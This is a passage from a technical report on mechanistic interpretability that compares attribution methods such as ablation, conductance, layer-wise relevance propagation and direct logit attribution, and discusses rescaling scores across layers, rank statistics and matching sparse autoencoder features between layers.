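| a × b | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a + b, but never more than 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation measures the effect of removing one feature from an otherwise intact network, so it does not divide a shared effect between the features that produce it. If an effect requires two features, each gets full credit, but if either feature alone is enough, neither gets any.

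### Conductance

Some methods do divide it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced a score called conductance, whose values at any single hidden layer add up exactly to the change in the output. It applies integrated gradients along a path from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. At each small step, the method multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the current slope of the output with respect to that neuron, and it adds up the products:

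conductance of y = ∫ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα, for α from 0 to 1

Here F is the output, y is the neuron's activation, and α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the actual input. Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote the formula as a sum over all the input variables, which was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) that this sum reduces to the simpler form above.

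The scores add up because of the chain rule. At each step, the change in the output equals the sum, over all the neurons in a layer, of each neuron's slope times its change. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives F(x) − F(x′) for any layer.

For a × b, suppose both features rise steadily from 0 to 1. The slope for a is the current value of b, which averages ½, so a has a conductance of ½, and so does b. In the case with a ceiling, each feature has a slope of 1 until the sum reaches the ceiling halfway, and 0 after that, so each conductance is again ½. The conductances in each layer now add up to 1.

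The drawback is that conductance no longer measures the effect of removing a feature. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, its scores predict the effect of resetting a whole layer to its baseline, but not of resetting only some of its neurons. They tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, by resetting the tenth of a layer's neurons that had changed most from the baseline. In the first convolutional layer, the conductance scores differed from the actual change in the output by 458 on average. Multiplying the slope by the change in activation, which doesn't conserve the total, gave an average error of 457.

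Dhamdhere and colleagues found something similar in an image classifier. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with ablation scores, while activation times gradient had a correlation of 0.92. They expected this, since removing units one at a time is much like taking a gradient. Conductance did better when they used a few high-scoring units to train new classifiers on four sets of labels. With five units, the average accuracy was 69% for conductance and 57% for activation times gradient.

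### Layer-wise relevance propagation

An older family of methods works backwards from the output. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced for image classifiers, the output itself is the starting amount of "relevance". Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. In its basic form the rule is

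Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so no relevance appears or disappears between layers.

In the two-layer network, the output of 3 passes 1 unit of relevance to the copy of a and 2 units to b. Since b gets its value entirely from a, its 2 units go back to a, which ends up with 3 at layer 1. Ablation gave the same numbers, as expected in a linear network.

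*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) uses LRP to rank attention heads in transformers. The rule is harder to apply there because a head multiplies how much to attend to a token by what to copy from it, and both depend on the input. A rule that credits each factor of a × b with the whole product counts the product twice. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) proves that additions conserve relevance but these multiplications do not, and it rescales relevance to restore the total. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) traces the discrepancy to a covariance between the attention scores and the head's input vectors. It treats the attention weights as constants, which corrects the total but gives a feature no credit for changing where a later head attends.

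More recent methods still lose a little of the amount they pass back through the layers. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), the constants (biases) in each layer absorb about 2.3% of it, which could become substantial over dozens of layers. The method's rank correlation with measured causal effects was only 0.39 across all 1,024 of the model's attention heads, mostly because about 900 of them have almost no effect and their order is largely noise. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also examines the gap between relevance and one-at-a-time ablation.

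If a method conserves the total at each layer, we can say that a feature holds 20% of its layer's relevance, but we still can't add scores across layers, because that counts the same total more than once. In the two-layer network, conductance and LRP both give 3 at layer 1 and 1 + 2 at layer 2, so a merged list adds up to 6 instead of 3.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct effects offer a way to count the output only once. In the two-layer network, a has a direct effect of 1 and b has a direct effect of 2, and together they make 3. The same works in a transformer, because the final vector is a sum of everything the layers have written. Direct logit attribution splits a token's logit into the parts that come from each component:

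logit ≈ Σ (c · u) / σ

Each c is what one component wrote at the last position, u is the direction the network reads to get this token's logit, and σ is the factor the final normalisation divides the vector by. The sum also includes the token's original vector. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains that the contributions are additive only if σ stays fixed at its value in the clean run. McGrath and colleagues show that, under this condition, a component's term in the sum equals its direct effect under zero ablation. One ordinary run gives every component's term without any ablations.

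The sum counts each effect once only if every entry is something that a layer newly wrote. With SAEs on the residual stream, a is counted twice: it has a direct effect of 1 after layer 1, and its copy after layer 2 also has a direct effect of 1. This raises the total to 4.

Direct effects can also reverse the ranking, which is a more serious drawback. The total effect of a is 3 and that of b is 2, so a ranks first. Their direct effects are 1 and 2, so b ranks first even though it only passes on a. Early features tend to rank higher by total effect, because their scores include the effects of everything that depends on them, while the last component to write the answer tends to rank higher by direct effect.

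McGrath and colleagues observed this split in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge. Ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In the last layers, the total effect was almost entirely direct, since few later layers remained to carry an indirect effect. For many early features, the direct effect is exactly zero. A feature at an earlier token position can influence the next token only through an attention head that carries its information to the last position, so direct logit attribution assigns it a score of zero.

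### Evidence that direct scores favour late layers

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured the size of this bias in a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. The units were individual MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. The later half of the network received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the later half's 16 highest-scoring units changed 32% of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29%. By this test the two halves matter almost equally, which the ranking by direct effect does not show.

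This is one model, and Oskin notes that others do not always show the same pattern. Across eleven models from other developers, between 55% and 93% of the units that carry most of a prediction's direct credit were in the last quarter of the layers, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. Oskin also searched for small sets of units that can produce a prediction while everything else at that position is set to zero, and between 28% and 76% of their members were in the last quarter. This suggests that late layers do hold more than an even share of the units that matter for a prediction, though less than direct credit implies. However, Oskin chose the candidates for the search using the same direct scores, so the search can't fully correct for them.

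Direct scores also overstate how much removing units lowers the logit. When Oskin removed the top 16 units of the whole model, the logit fell by only half as much as their direct scores predicted, because the remaining units partly made up for the loss.

Direct attribution can also make circuits too large. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that, in transformers that find formulas to fit data, circuits chosen by direct logit attribution contain many more components than circuits found by patching. The difference depends partly on an arbitrary cut-off for including a component.

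### Three sources of error

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, explain where direct scores go wrong. They rank attention heads by how much each one writes towards the correct answer, on questions about a fact hidden in a long text. They identify three sources of error:

- **Final normalisation.** The network rescales the last vector before it computes the logits, and the direct score leaves this out. The factor is about the same for every head at a given step, so it doesn't change their order at that step, but it varies from one step to the next.
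- **Later attention.** Heads in later layers may read what a head wrote and amplify or cancel it. The direct score can then be too low, or even have the wrong sign.
- **Later MLPs.** What a head writes may point towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. Its direct score can then be close to zero, however important the head is.

The errors from later attention and later MLPs are worst for early heads, which have the most layers after them. These errors can also make a score too high. Suppose that layer 2 of the small network computed b = −a and the output were a + b. Then a would have a direct effect of 1 but a total effect of 0, because b cancels a in the output. McGrath and colleagues found late MLPs that partly cancel earlier contributions in this way.

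A tuned lens can reduce the errors from normalisation and later attention. It is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that predicts the final logits from that layer's vector. No linear map can fully represent what later MLPs do, so the error from those MLPs remains.

Gema and colleagues' highest-scoring heads were mostly in late layers, which could have been a result of the bias, so they checked in two ways. In Gemma-3-27B, they corrected the scores with a tuned lens. The scores were still concentrated in layers 35 to 60, and the correction revealed only two additional heads, both in layer 11. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they patched one head at a time, which measures total effects, including those that pass through later MLPs. The top ten heads by this measure were also mostly in the upper layers. The concentration in late layers therefore seems to be real for this task.

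The top-ten lists from direct scores and from patching had only two heads in common in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. Direct scores were a fair guide to which region of the network matters, but they did not reliably identify the single heads with the largest total effects. The heads with the highest direct scores were clearly important as a group. Ablating the top 50 in Qwen3-8B reduced a measure of answer quality from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads barely changed it. In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in layer 0 also ranked highly by direct score but not by patching. Gema and colleagues could not tell whether later layers discard the output of these heads or whether other heads compensate when one is removed.

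## Putting scores from different layers on one scale

A merged ranking compares scores from different layers, so those scores have to mean the same thing. Exact ablation scores are all in the units of the metric. If the metric is the gap between two logits, a score of 3 means that removing the feature shrank the gap by 3, whatever the layer. But the removals can differ greatly in size from layer to layer, and the features come from separately trained SAEs that may differ in quality.

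### Unequal removals and unequal SAEs

The vectors in the residual stream usually get longer with depth. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) explains that each layer adds a vector to the stream, and the sum grows whenever the added vector points even partly in the stream's direction. Suppose one feature contributes a vector of length 5 at layer 5, where the stream has length 50, and another contributes a vector of length 5 at layer 20, where the stream has length 500. Ablating the first feature removes a vector a tenth as long as the stream, while ablating the second removes one a hundredth as long. Later layers rescale the stream to a standard size before using it, so ablating the second feature changes their input much less.

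Late scores are not necessarily too low. Late layers can write longer vectors as the stream grows, and the layers after a removal can amplify a change as well as damp it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes layers alternately damping and amplifying a change, but leaves open whether the change typically grows or shrinks as it passes through a trained network.

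Differences between SAEs also affect how scores compare across layers. If the SAE at one layer has a large error, part of the behaviour may run through the error, and no feature gets credit for it. The number of features that fire on each token matters too. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Sarkar and Deka counted 1,427 high-scoring features in the largest dictionary, using SAEs that kept the average number of active features constant across dictionary sizes. With SAEs that let more features fire at once in larger dictionaries, the count reached 28,801.

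### A 20-fold fall in Gemma-2-2B

Sarkar and Deka also measured how the size of high scores changes with depth. They estimated scores from gradients for all 16,384 SAE features at each of eight layers, using 200 passages of general text. Their metric was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution moves, and they ignored the sign of each effect. The score separating a layer's top 2% of features from the rest fell 20-fold, from 0.000227 at layer 1 to 0.0000113 at layer 23.

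One fixed threshold would therefore admit very different shares of features at different layers. The layer 1 value would admit 2% of features at layer 1 and fewer at layer 23, while the layer 23 value would admit 2% at layer 23 and more at layer 1. Sarkar and Deka write in a caption that a fixed threshold over-counts causally active features in late layers, but a falling cutoff implies that it under-counts them.

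Whether this is a miscount depends on what the researcher wants to count. If removing a late feature changes the output less, a fixed threshold should admit fewer late features. Calling it an error assumes that the same proportion of features matters at every layer, which can't be determined from the measurement. Some of the fall may also come from the gradient estimates, whose errors differ between layers.

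Several equalities in the same work follow from the 2% rule and are not evidence about the models. The number of "causal" features is 328 at all eight layers because 2% of 16,384 is 328. It is also 328 in Gemma-2-9B, which has 3.5 times as many parameters, for the same reason. The counts of 2,622 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1,311 for Pythia-410M are 2% of dictionaries with 131,072 and 65,536 features. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge this. They also ran a more informative test by applying the cutoff from Gemma-2-9B to the scores from Gemma-2-2B. This selected 336 features, so the high scores in the two models are of similar size.

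That test implies a cutoff of about 0.000045 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which is consistent with the fall in the cutoff from layer 1 to layer 23. But for their experiments with larger dictionaries, Sarkar and Deka give a cutoff of 0.00000356 at layer 12, about a twelfth of the implied value and lower than the cutoff at layer 23. The two runs presumably differed in some setting. An absolute threshold from one run may therefore not be valid for another, even on the same layer.

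### What each way of rescaling discards

Suppose layer 5 has features A, B and C with scores of 10, 9 and 8, and layer 20 has features D, E and F with scores of 3, 1 and 0.5. Without scaling, the top three features all come from layer 5.

A common remedy is to divide each score by its layer's l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. For layer 5 this is √(100 + 81 + 64) = 15.65, and for layer 20 it is √(9 + 1 + 0.25) = 3.20. Feature D now scores 3 / 3.20 = 0.94 and A scores 10 / 15.65 = 0.64, so layer 20's best feature comes first. The table shows this and several other rules. A z-score is a score's distance from its layer's mean in standard deviations, and min–max scaling rescales each layer's scores to run from 0 to 1. The last column uses assumed average scores for matched random features, 7 at layer 5 and 0.3 at layer 20.

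| Feature | Layer | Raw score | Divided by l2 norm | Share of layer's total | z-score | Min–max | Excess over random controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 10 | 0.64 | 37% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 0.57 | 33% | 0.00 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 0.51 | 30% | −1.00 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 20 | 3 | 0.94 | 67% | 1.13 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| E | 20 | 1 | 0.31 | 22% | −0.38 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
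| F | 20 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 11% | −0.76 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Dividing by the l2 norm or by the total discards the layer's overall strength. If layer 20's scores were 0.003, 0.001 and 0.0005, D would still get 0.94 and still come first. A feature can therefore reach the top of the list because of noise in a layer that plays no part in the behaviour.

Both rules also give lower scaled scores to features in a layer whose effect is spread over many features. If a hundred features each score 1, the l2 norm is 10 and each scaled score is 0.1. If another layer has a single feature with a score of 1, its scaled score is 1, even though removing it does as much damage as removing any one of the hundred. An SAE that splits one direction into several features lowers their scaled scores in the same way.

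Shares also have a problem when scores differ in sign, because positive and negative scores can nearly cancel and leave a total close to zero. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this and keeps each feature's sign. Shares make most sense for methods that conserve the total between layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes one such method, relevance patching, which replaces the gradient in an attribution estimate with a relevance signal that keeps its total from one layer to the next. Each layer's total is then already nearly the same, so taking shares changes little.

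A z-score discards the layer's mean as well as its spread. In the example, this puts C last, below F, although removing C lowers the metric by 8 and removing F lowers it by only 0.5. Min–max scaling gives both C and F a score of zero. It also depends on only the minimum and maximum scores in each layer, so one extreme feature pushes the scaled scores of all the others close together.

Percentiles keep only the order within each layer. A ties with D, B with E, and C with F, and the gap between 3 and 1 counts for no more than the gap between 10 and 9. Features that never fire can distort percentiles too. In the SAE that Sarkar and Deka used for Pythia-410M, 58% of the features were inactive, so the top 2% of the dictionary was 4.8% of the working features. For Gemma-2-2B, the top 2% was 2.1% of the working features. Percentiles should leave out inactive features.

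There is some evidence that percentiles within layers can work better. *Contribution Weights* (2026) ranked tokens by their contribution to attention layers and removed them in order. The results became more erratic in Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B, which have several attention sinks (tokens that draw much of the attention), when percentiles were taken over the whole network instead of within each layer. But this shows only that within-layer percentiles give a steadier order of removal, and the experiment used tokens rather than SAE features.

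Taking the same number of features from every layer, such as the top ten, discards all information about how the layers compare. The researcher sets each layer's share in advance, so the combined list can't be evidence that the behaviour depends on one part of the network.

Subtracting the average score of matched random features has the advantage of keeping the result in logits. It removes only the damage that ablating almost any similar feature at that layer would cause. In the example, A remains first, but D moves up to second. The method needs extra ablations at every layer, and its result depends on which properties the researcher matches. Dividing the difference by the spread of the random features' scores as well gives a measure of how unusual an effect is, rather than how large.

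For exact ablation scores, the raw list with controls at each layer is the best starting point, because raw scores still measure each ablation's effect on the output. An l2-scaled list beside it shows which features stand out within their own layers. If a conclusion about where a behaviour arises holds only after scaling, that conclusion may be an artefact of the scaling.

### The same problem in pruning

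Researchers who prune networks, removing parts to make them smaller and faster, have compared scores across layers for much longer. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) tested several quickly computed scores against exact ablation. One of their networks was VGG-16, an image classifier they had further trained to recognise 200 kinds of bird. They removed each of its 4,224 feature maps (the outputs of its convolutional filters) in turn and ranked the maps by the absolute change in loss.

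Their own score, the Taylor criterion, takes little compute. It is the absolute value of activation times gradient, so it is essentially attribution patching with a replacement value of zero. They compared it with older criteria, including the size of a filter's weights and optimal brain damage, a 1990 method that uses second derivatives. The table gives the rank correlation of each criterion with the ablation ranking. The first column of numbers is the average over single layers, and the other columns are for all 13 convolutional layers in one list.

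| Criterion | Within layers | All layers, raw | Share of total | l2 norm | Min–max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taylor | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Optimal brain damage | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Weight magnitude | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The Taylor criterion ranks feature maps well within a layer, but almost all of its agreement with the ablation ranking disappears when the layers are combined into one list. The raw scores rank maps in the first layers too high. Dividing each layer's scores by their l2 norm raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.73, and from 0.02 to 0.70 on a set of flower images.

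Scaling slightly lowers the figures for the optimal brain damage and weight magnitude criteria. In AlexNet, another image classifier, it lowers the correlation for weight magnitude on the ImageNet photographs from 0.67 to 0.44.

These results don't justify rescaling exact ablation scores. Molchanov and colleagues used a merged list of raw ablation effects from all layers, with no scaling, as their ground truth, and l2 scaling brought gradient estimates closer to that list. Rescaling the exact scores would move them away from the same list that was used to show scaling helped. The results do give a good reason to check the scale of estimated scores against exact ablations at each layer.

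Huang, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Pruning Criteria for Convolutional Neural Network*, show how two scores can agree within every layer and still disagree about the whole network. One score is the sum of the absolute weights in a filter, and the other is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a filter has d weights with a typical size (standard deviation) of σ, the sum is about 0.8σd and the root is about σ√d. Suppose that filters at layer A have 100 weights with σ = 1, and filters at layer B have 400 weights with σ = 0.4:

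| Layer | Sum of absolute weights | Root of sum of squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 10 |
| B | 128 | 8 |

The sum ranks layer B's filters higher and the root ranks layer A's higher, only because the two formulas depend differently on the number of weights. Huang and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in VGG-16. In ResNet56, another image classifier, the first group of layers has much smaller scores than the later ones, so pruning from one merged list removes the early filters first. Huang and colleagues recommend scaling the scores or keeping a minimum number of filters in every layer.

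Recent methods for language models still apply such corrections. *TriSP* (2026) converts scores to z-scores within each layer and then uses one threshold for the whole model. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) uses min–max scaling to choose which parameters to protect during further training. In the paper's illustration, this spreads the protected parameters evenly over the layers, which is unbiased only if the layers matter equally.

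Treating layers equally can also do harm. According to *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), removing the same fraction of weights from every layer puts the smallest layer at risk of failing first, because it has so few weights. Pruning by one merged list can empty a whole layer too, so some methods guarantee each layer a minimum.

One reason to balance layers in pruning doesn't apply to causal attribution. A pruned network has to keep working, and in many architectures it can't if one layer is empty. Some layers may contribute nothing to the behaviour being explained, though, and an attribution method that gives every layer its share of entries would hide this.

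### Rank correlation, overlap and Borda counts

The standard statistics for ranks compare different orderings of the same items, so discarding the scores and combining only the ranks may not avoid the problem of scale.

The rank correlations in this report are mostly Spearman's. If two lists rank the same N items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (N(N² − 1))

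Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose two methods rank ten features of one layer identically except that they swap the first two. The ranks of those two features each differ by d = 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/990 = 0.988. Tied features each need the average of the ranks they span, as *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) sets out, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Ties are common in SAE sweeps because every feature that stays inactive on the test inputs has a score of zero.

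Kendall's tau is the fraction of item pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the fraction that they put in opposite orders. Zhang and Wang report values from 0.35 to 0.72 between gradient estimates and exact patching of attention heads. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.35 means that about 68% of pairs are in the same order, and 0.72 means 86%.

Both measures give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top, which suits sweeps badly, since most features have scores near zero and their order is largely noise. Rank-biased overlap puts more weight on the top. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) gives the formula:

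RBO = (1 − p) Σ pᵈ⁻¹ · (overlap at depth d) / d, for d = 1, 2, 3, …

The overlap at depth d is the number of items that appear in the first d places of both lists. The parameter p is the probability that a reader who has looked at one rank goes on to the next, so a small p concentrates the weight at the top. With p = 0.5, swapping the first and second features in a long list gives an RBO of 0.5, and swapping the second and third gives 0.875. Spearman's correlation is the same for both swaps.

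Corsi and Urbano (2024) note in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that rank-biased overlap also works on lists that share only some items. They show that its value can change substantially depending on how ties are handled.

A Borda count combines several rankings into one by adding up each item's ranks. If a feature ranks first under zero ablation, third under mean ablation and second under resample ablation, its total is 6, and the features with the lowest totals come first in the combined list. Elkerdawy, Elhoushi and colleagues (2020), in *To Filter Prune, or to Layer Prune, That Is The Question*, do this with whole layers, ranking them by several criteria and adding the ranks.

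None of these methods can merge the feature rankings of layers 5 and 20, because no feature appears in both. Spearman's formula uses the difference between an item's two ranks, and a Borda count adds them, but each feature here has only one rank. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) notes that Kendall's tau requires both lists to contain exactly the same items. Rank-biased overlap is zero when the lists have no items in common.

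Filling in missing ranks can produce a misleading correlation when the lists come from different layers. *Follow the Features* (2026) compares the most important features of one SAE on two datasets. When a feature is in the top k for only one dataset, it gets rank k + 1 for the other. This is reasonable there, because both lists draw on the same dictionary of about 65,000 features, and over the full dictionary the correlation is 0.91. If a researcher did the same with the top three features of two different layers, each of the six features would be missing from one list, and Spearman's correlation would be −0.87. This would look like strong disagreement between the layers, even though the lists have no features in common and their rankings can't be compared.

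Rankings from different layers can be compared if the items are the same at every layer. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) ranks the same examples at each layer by how typical they are of a category, based on the overlap of their active SAE features, and measures how closely the rankings agree. Merging rankings of the features themselves requires either a way to match features between layers or scores in shared units.

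### Single-token features at 208 layers

The largest test of how ablation scores vary with depth and with the choice of SAE is the study of single-token features by Cho and colleagues. They counted a layer as significant if removing these features lowered the token's logit more than removing random features with similar activation strength, after a correction for the number of layers tested. The 178 significant layers, out of 208, are unevenly spread:

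| Model | SAE family | Significant layers | Mean score, first quarter of layers | Mean score, last quarter of layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 0.020 | 0.262 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 0.006 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 0.070 | 0.229 |
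| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | not given | not given |

(The means for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B are plain averages of the results for the first and last ten and eight layers.)

Testing for significance compares scores with random controls but discards the size of the effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, layers 0 and 1 are both significant, but the average score is 0.006 at layer 0 and 1.83 at layer 1. The last layer is not significant, but it had only one feature to test.

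The choice of control also matters. At layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, Cho and colleagues also compared the single-token features with other features whose directions were as close as possible to the same token's embedding, the model's initial vector for that token. The single-token features scored 1.91 on average, compared with 1.32 for these stricter controls. Most of the large score at this layer therefore comes with pointing roughly towards the token's embedding, and only 0.59 is specific to the single-token features.

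In the Gemma models, scores rise with depth. On Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, they are 13 times higher in the last quarter of the layers than in the first. Sarkar and Deka found that scores fell 20-fold with depth in the same model, using SAEs from the same collection. The different metrics probably explain much of this contradiction. The logit of one token captures what a late feature writes directly to the output, while the KL divergence measures any change in the output, including the scattered effects of disturbing many later layers. Cho and colleagues found that this disturbance was 4 to 16 times greater for early features than for late ones. The two studies also scored different features, and only Cho and colleagues used exact ablation.

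No single correction for depth could put both sets of scores on one scale, because it would have to raise the late-layer scores in one set and lower them in the other. A correction learned on Gemma also wouldn't suit Llama-3.1-8B, where the scores peak at layer 1.

Results also differ between SAE families on the same model. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of features that respond to the same token at the same layer in the two smaller Gemma models. Removing the BatchTopK feature lowered the token by an average of 278 places in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, compared with 196 for the Gemma Scope feature. For the token "al" at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the BatchTopK feature scored 2.72 and the Gemma Scope feature 0.38.

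BatchTopK SAEs limit how many features can be active at once, while Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs keep every feature above a learned threshold. This difference alone does not explain the gap. When Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with equally large dictionaries at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the JumpReLU features did more damage. The researchers suspect that other parts of the training recipe also contribute.

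Within the TopK family, sparser SAEs had higher average scores. At the same layer, the average was 0.152 for an SAE that keeps 25 features active, 0.094 for 50, 0.060 for 75 and 0.036 for 100. Using the sparsest SAE at one layer and the densest at another could therefore produce a fourfold difference between the layers that comes entirely from the SAEs.

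## When one feature appears at many layers

A merged ranking counts each entry as a separate cause, which is right only if features at different layers are distinct. This is doubtful in a residual stream, because whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. In the two-layer network above, feature a appeared twice in the merged list, with a score of 3 after layer 1 and 1 after layer 2. SAEs on a real network's residual stream can list one feature at many layers, with a different feature number each time.

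Two similar features at different layers can be related in three ways:

- **Carried:** one layer writes the feature, and it is still in the stream at the later layer, nearly unchanged. The two entries measure the same vector.
- **Refined:** a layer in between has changed the feature, for example by narrowing the inputs it responds to.
- **Rebuilt:** a later layer computes the feature afresh from other information, so it would be there even if the earlier one were missing.

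Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, found apparent examples of the first two in GPT-2 small. A feature for the word "panic" appears from layer 0 to layer 5. A layer 2 feature responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related layer 4 feature responds more specifically to evidence in court.

### Matching features between layers

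The simplest way to match features from two layers is to compare their decoder directions, the d vectors that an SAE learns. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The comparison needs no data, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing at both layers.

Another way is to compare when the features fire. Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and computed the correlation between the activations of every pair of features in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs. They also measured how often an earlier feature fires when a later one does, which can reveal later features that combine several earlier ones. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia behaves roughly like a logical AND of two layer 1 features, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, since it almost never fires unless both do.

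Comparing two features' directions can give a completely different result from comparing when they fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* for SAEs trained at the same point in a network. Two features can have identical directions but never fire together, for example if one fires only in legal text and the other only in medical text. It is also possible for features that always fire together to have directions at right angles.

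A third method, SAE Match, pairs all the features of two layers at once. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, look for the one-to-one pairing π that minimises

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′π(i)‖²

where d and d′ are the directions at the two layers. Because the stream's vectors grow with depth, they first multiply each direction by the activation level at which its feature switches on. The drawback is that every feature gets a partner, even if it has no real counterpart. A pairing is evidence of a shared feature only if the distance is small.

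A method that looks for a single close match can miss a feature that splits. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when a feature's firings are divided among several features in the other dictionary, its activation similarity with each one is the square root of the share of energy (average squared activation) that one receives. If the feature splits evenly in two, its similarity with each half is √0.5 ≈ 0.71. With a cutoff of 0.95, it would count as lost unless one of the two kept at least about 90% of the energy.

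Errors also build up along a chain. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and in the worst case the angles add up. A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees, so five such links can total 91 degrees, and the first and last features need not be correlated at all. The "panic" feature is safer because its five links have correlations from 0.97 to 0.99, which guarantee a correlation of at least 0.64 between layer 0 and layer 5.

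### How many features persist

The share of features found to persist from one layer to the next depends heavily on the matching rule. With a cutoff of 0.95, Balcells and colleagues found that more than half of the features at each layer of GPT-2 small had no counterpart in the next, rising to 80% in the later layers. They chose the cutoff by judging whether the descriptions of paired features meant the same thing. Using a cosine cutoff of 0.3 on the same SAEs, Cho and colleagues found that 60% to 70% of features persist between adjacent layers after the first few layers.

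A feature might also seem to vanish because the next SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the next layer's SAE error and found no sign of them. They suspect these features split or merged.

Balagansky and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the descriptions of features matched across layers of Gemma 2 meant the same thing. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually but was still substantial after about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had the same meaning.

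Some of this early turnover probably comes from the SAEs rather than the network. The SAE at layer 2 had 141 active features on average, compared with 59 at layer 3 and 125 at layer 4. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar numbers of active features, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations much better.

More recent figures from biology are even lower. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tracks features in a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2% to 3% of features match one in the adjacent layer, and the few that persist longer rarely correspond to known biology. The paper concludes that the network rebuilds its biological content at every layer. But the matching used only decoder directions, so it could not distinguish a feature that persisted in a new direction from one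 that the network had computed anew.

### Flow graphs

A flow graph records where a feature seems to come from at each layer. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, start with a feature in the residual stream and look for its closest match by cosine similarity in three places: the stream before that layer, the layer's attention output and its MLP output. They interpret the results as follows:

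| Match in the earlier stream | Match in attention or MLP output | Likely history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Carried ("translated") |
| Yes | Yes | Changed ("processed") |
| No | Yes | New ("newborn") |
| No | No | Unexplained |

Repeating this layer by layer gives a graph that traces the feature through the network. Laptev and colleagues sampled tokens from four kinds of text and checked which matches were active in Gemma 2 2B. In the first six layers, many features had no active match. After layer 18, fewer features came from the MLP alone and more came from the earlier stream alone. This suggests that late features persist more than earlier ones, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2 small. The models and the matching rules both differ, so it isn't clear which explains the reversal.

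When a match appears in both places, the MLP may have refined the earlier feature, or it may have rebuilt the feature without using the earlier one. To find out which, a researcher has to remove the earlier feature and check whether the later one still appears.

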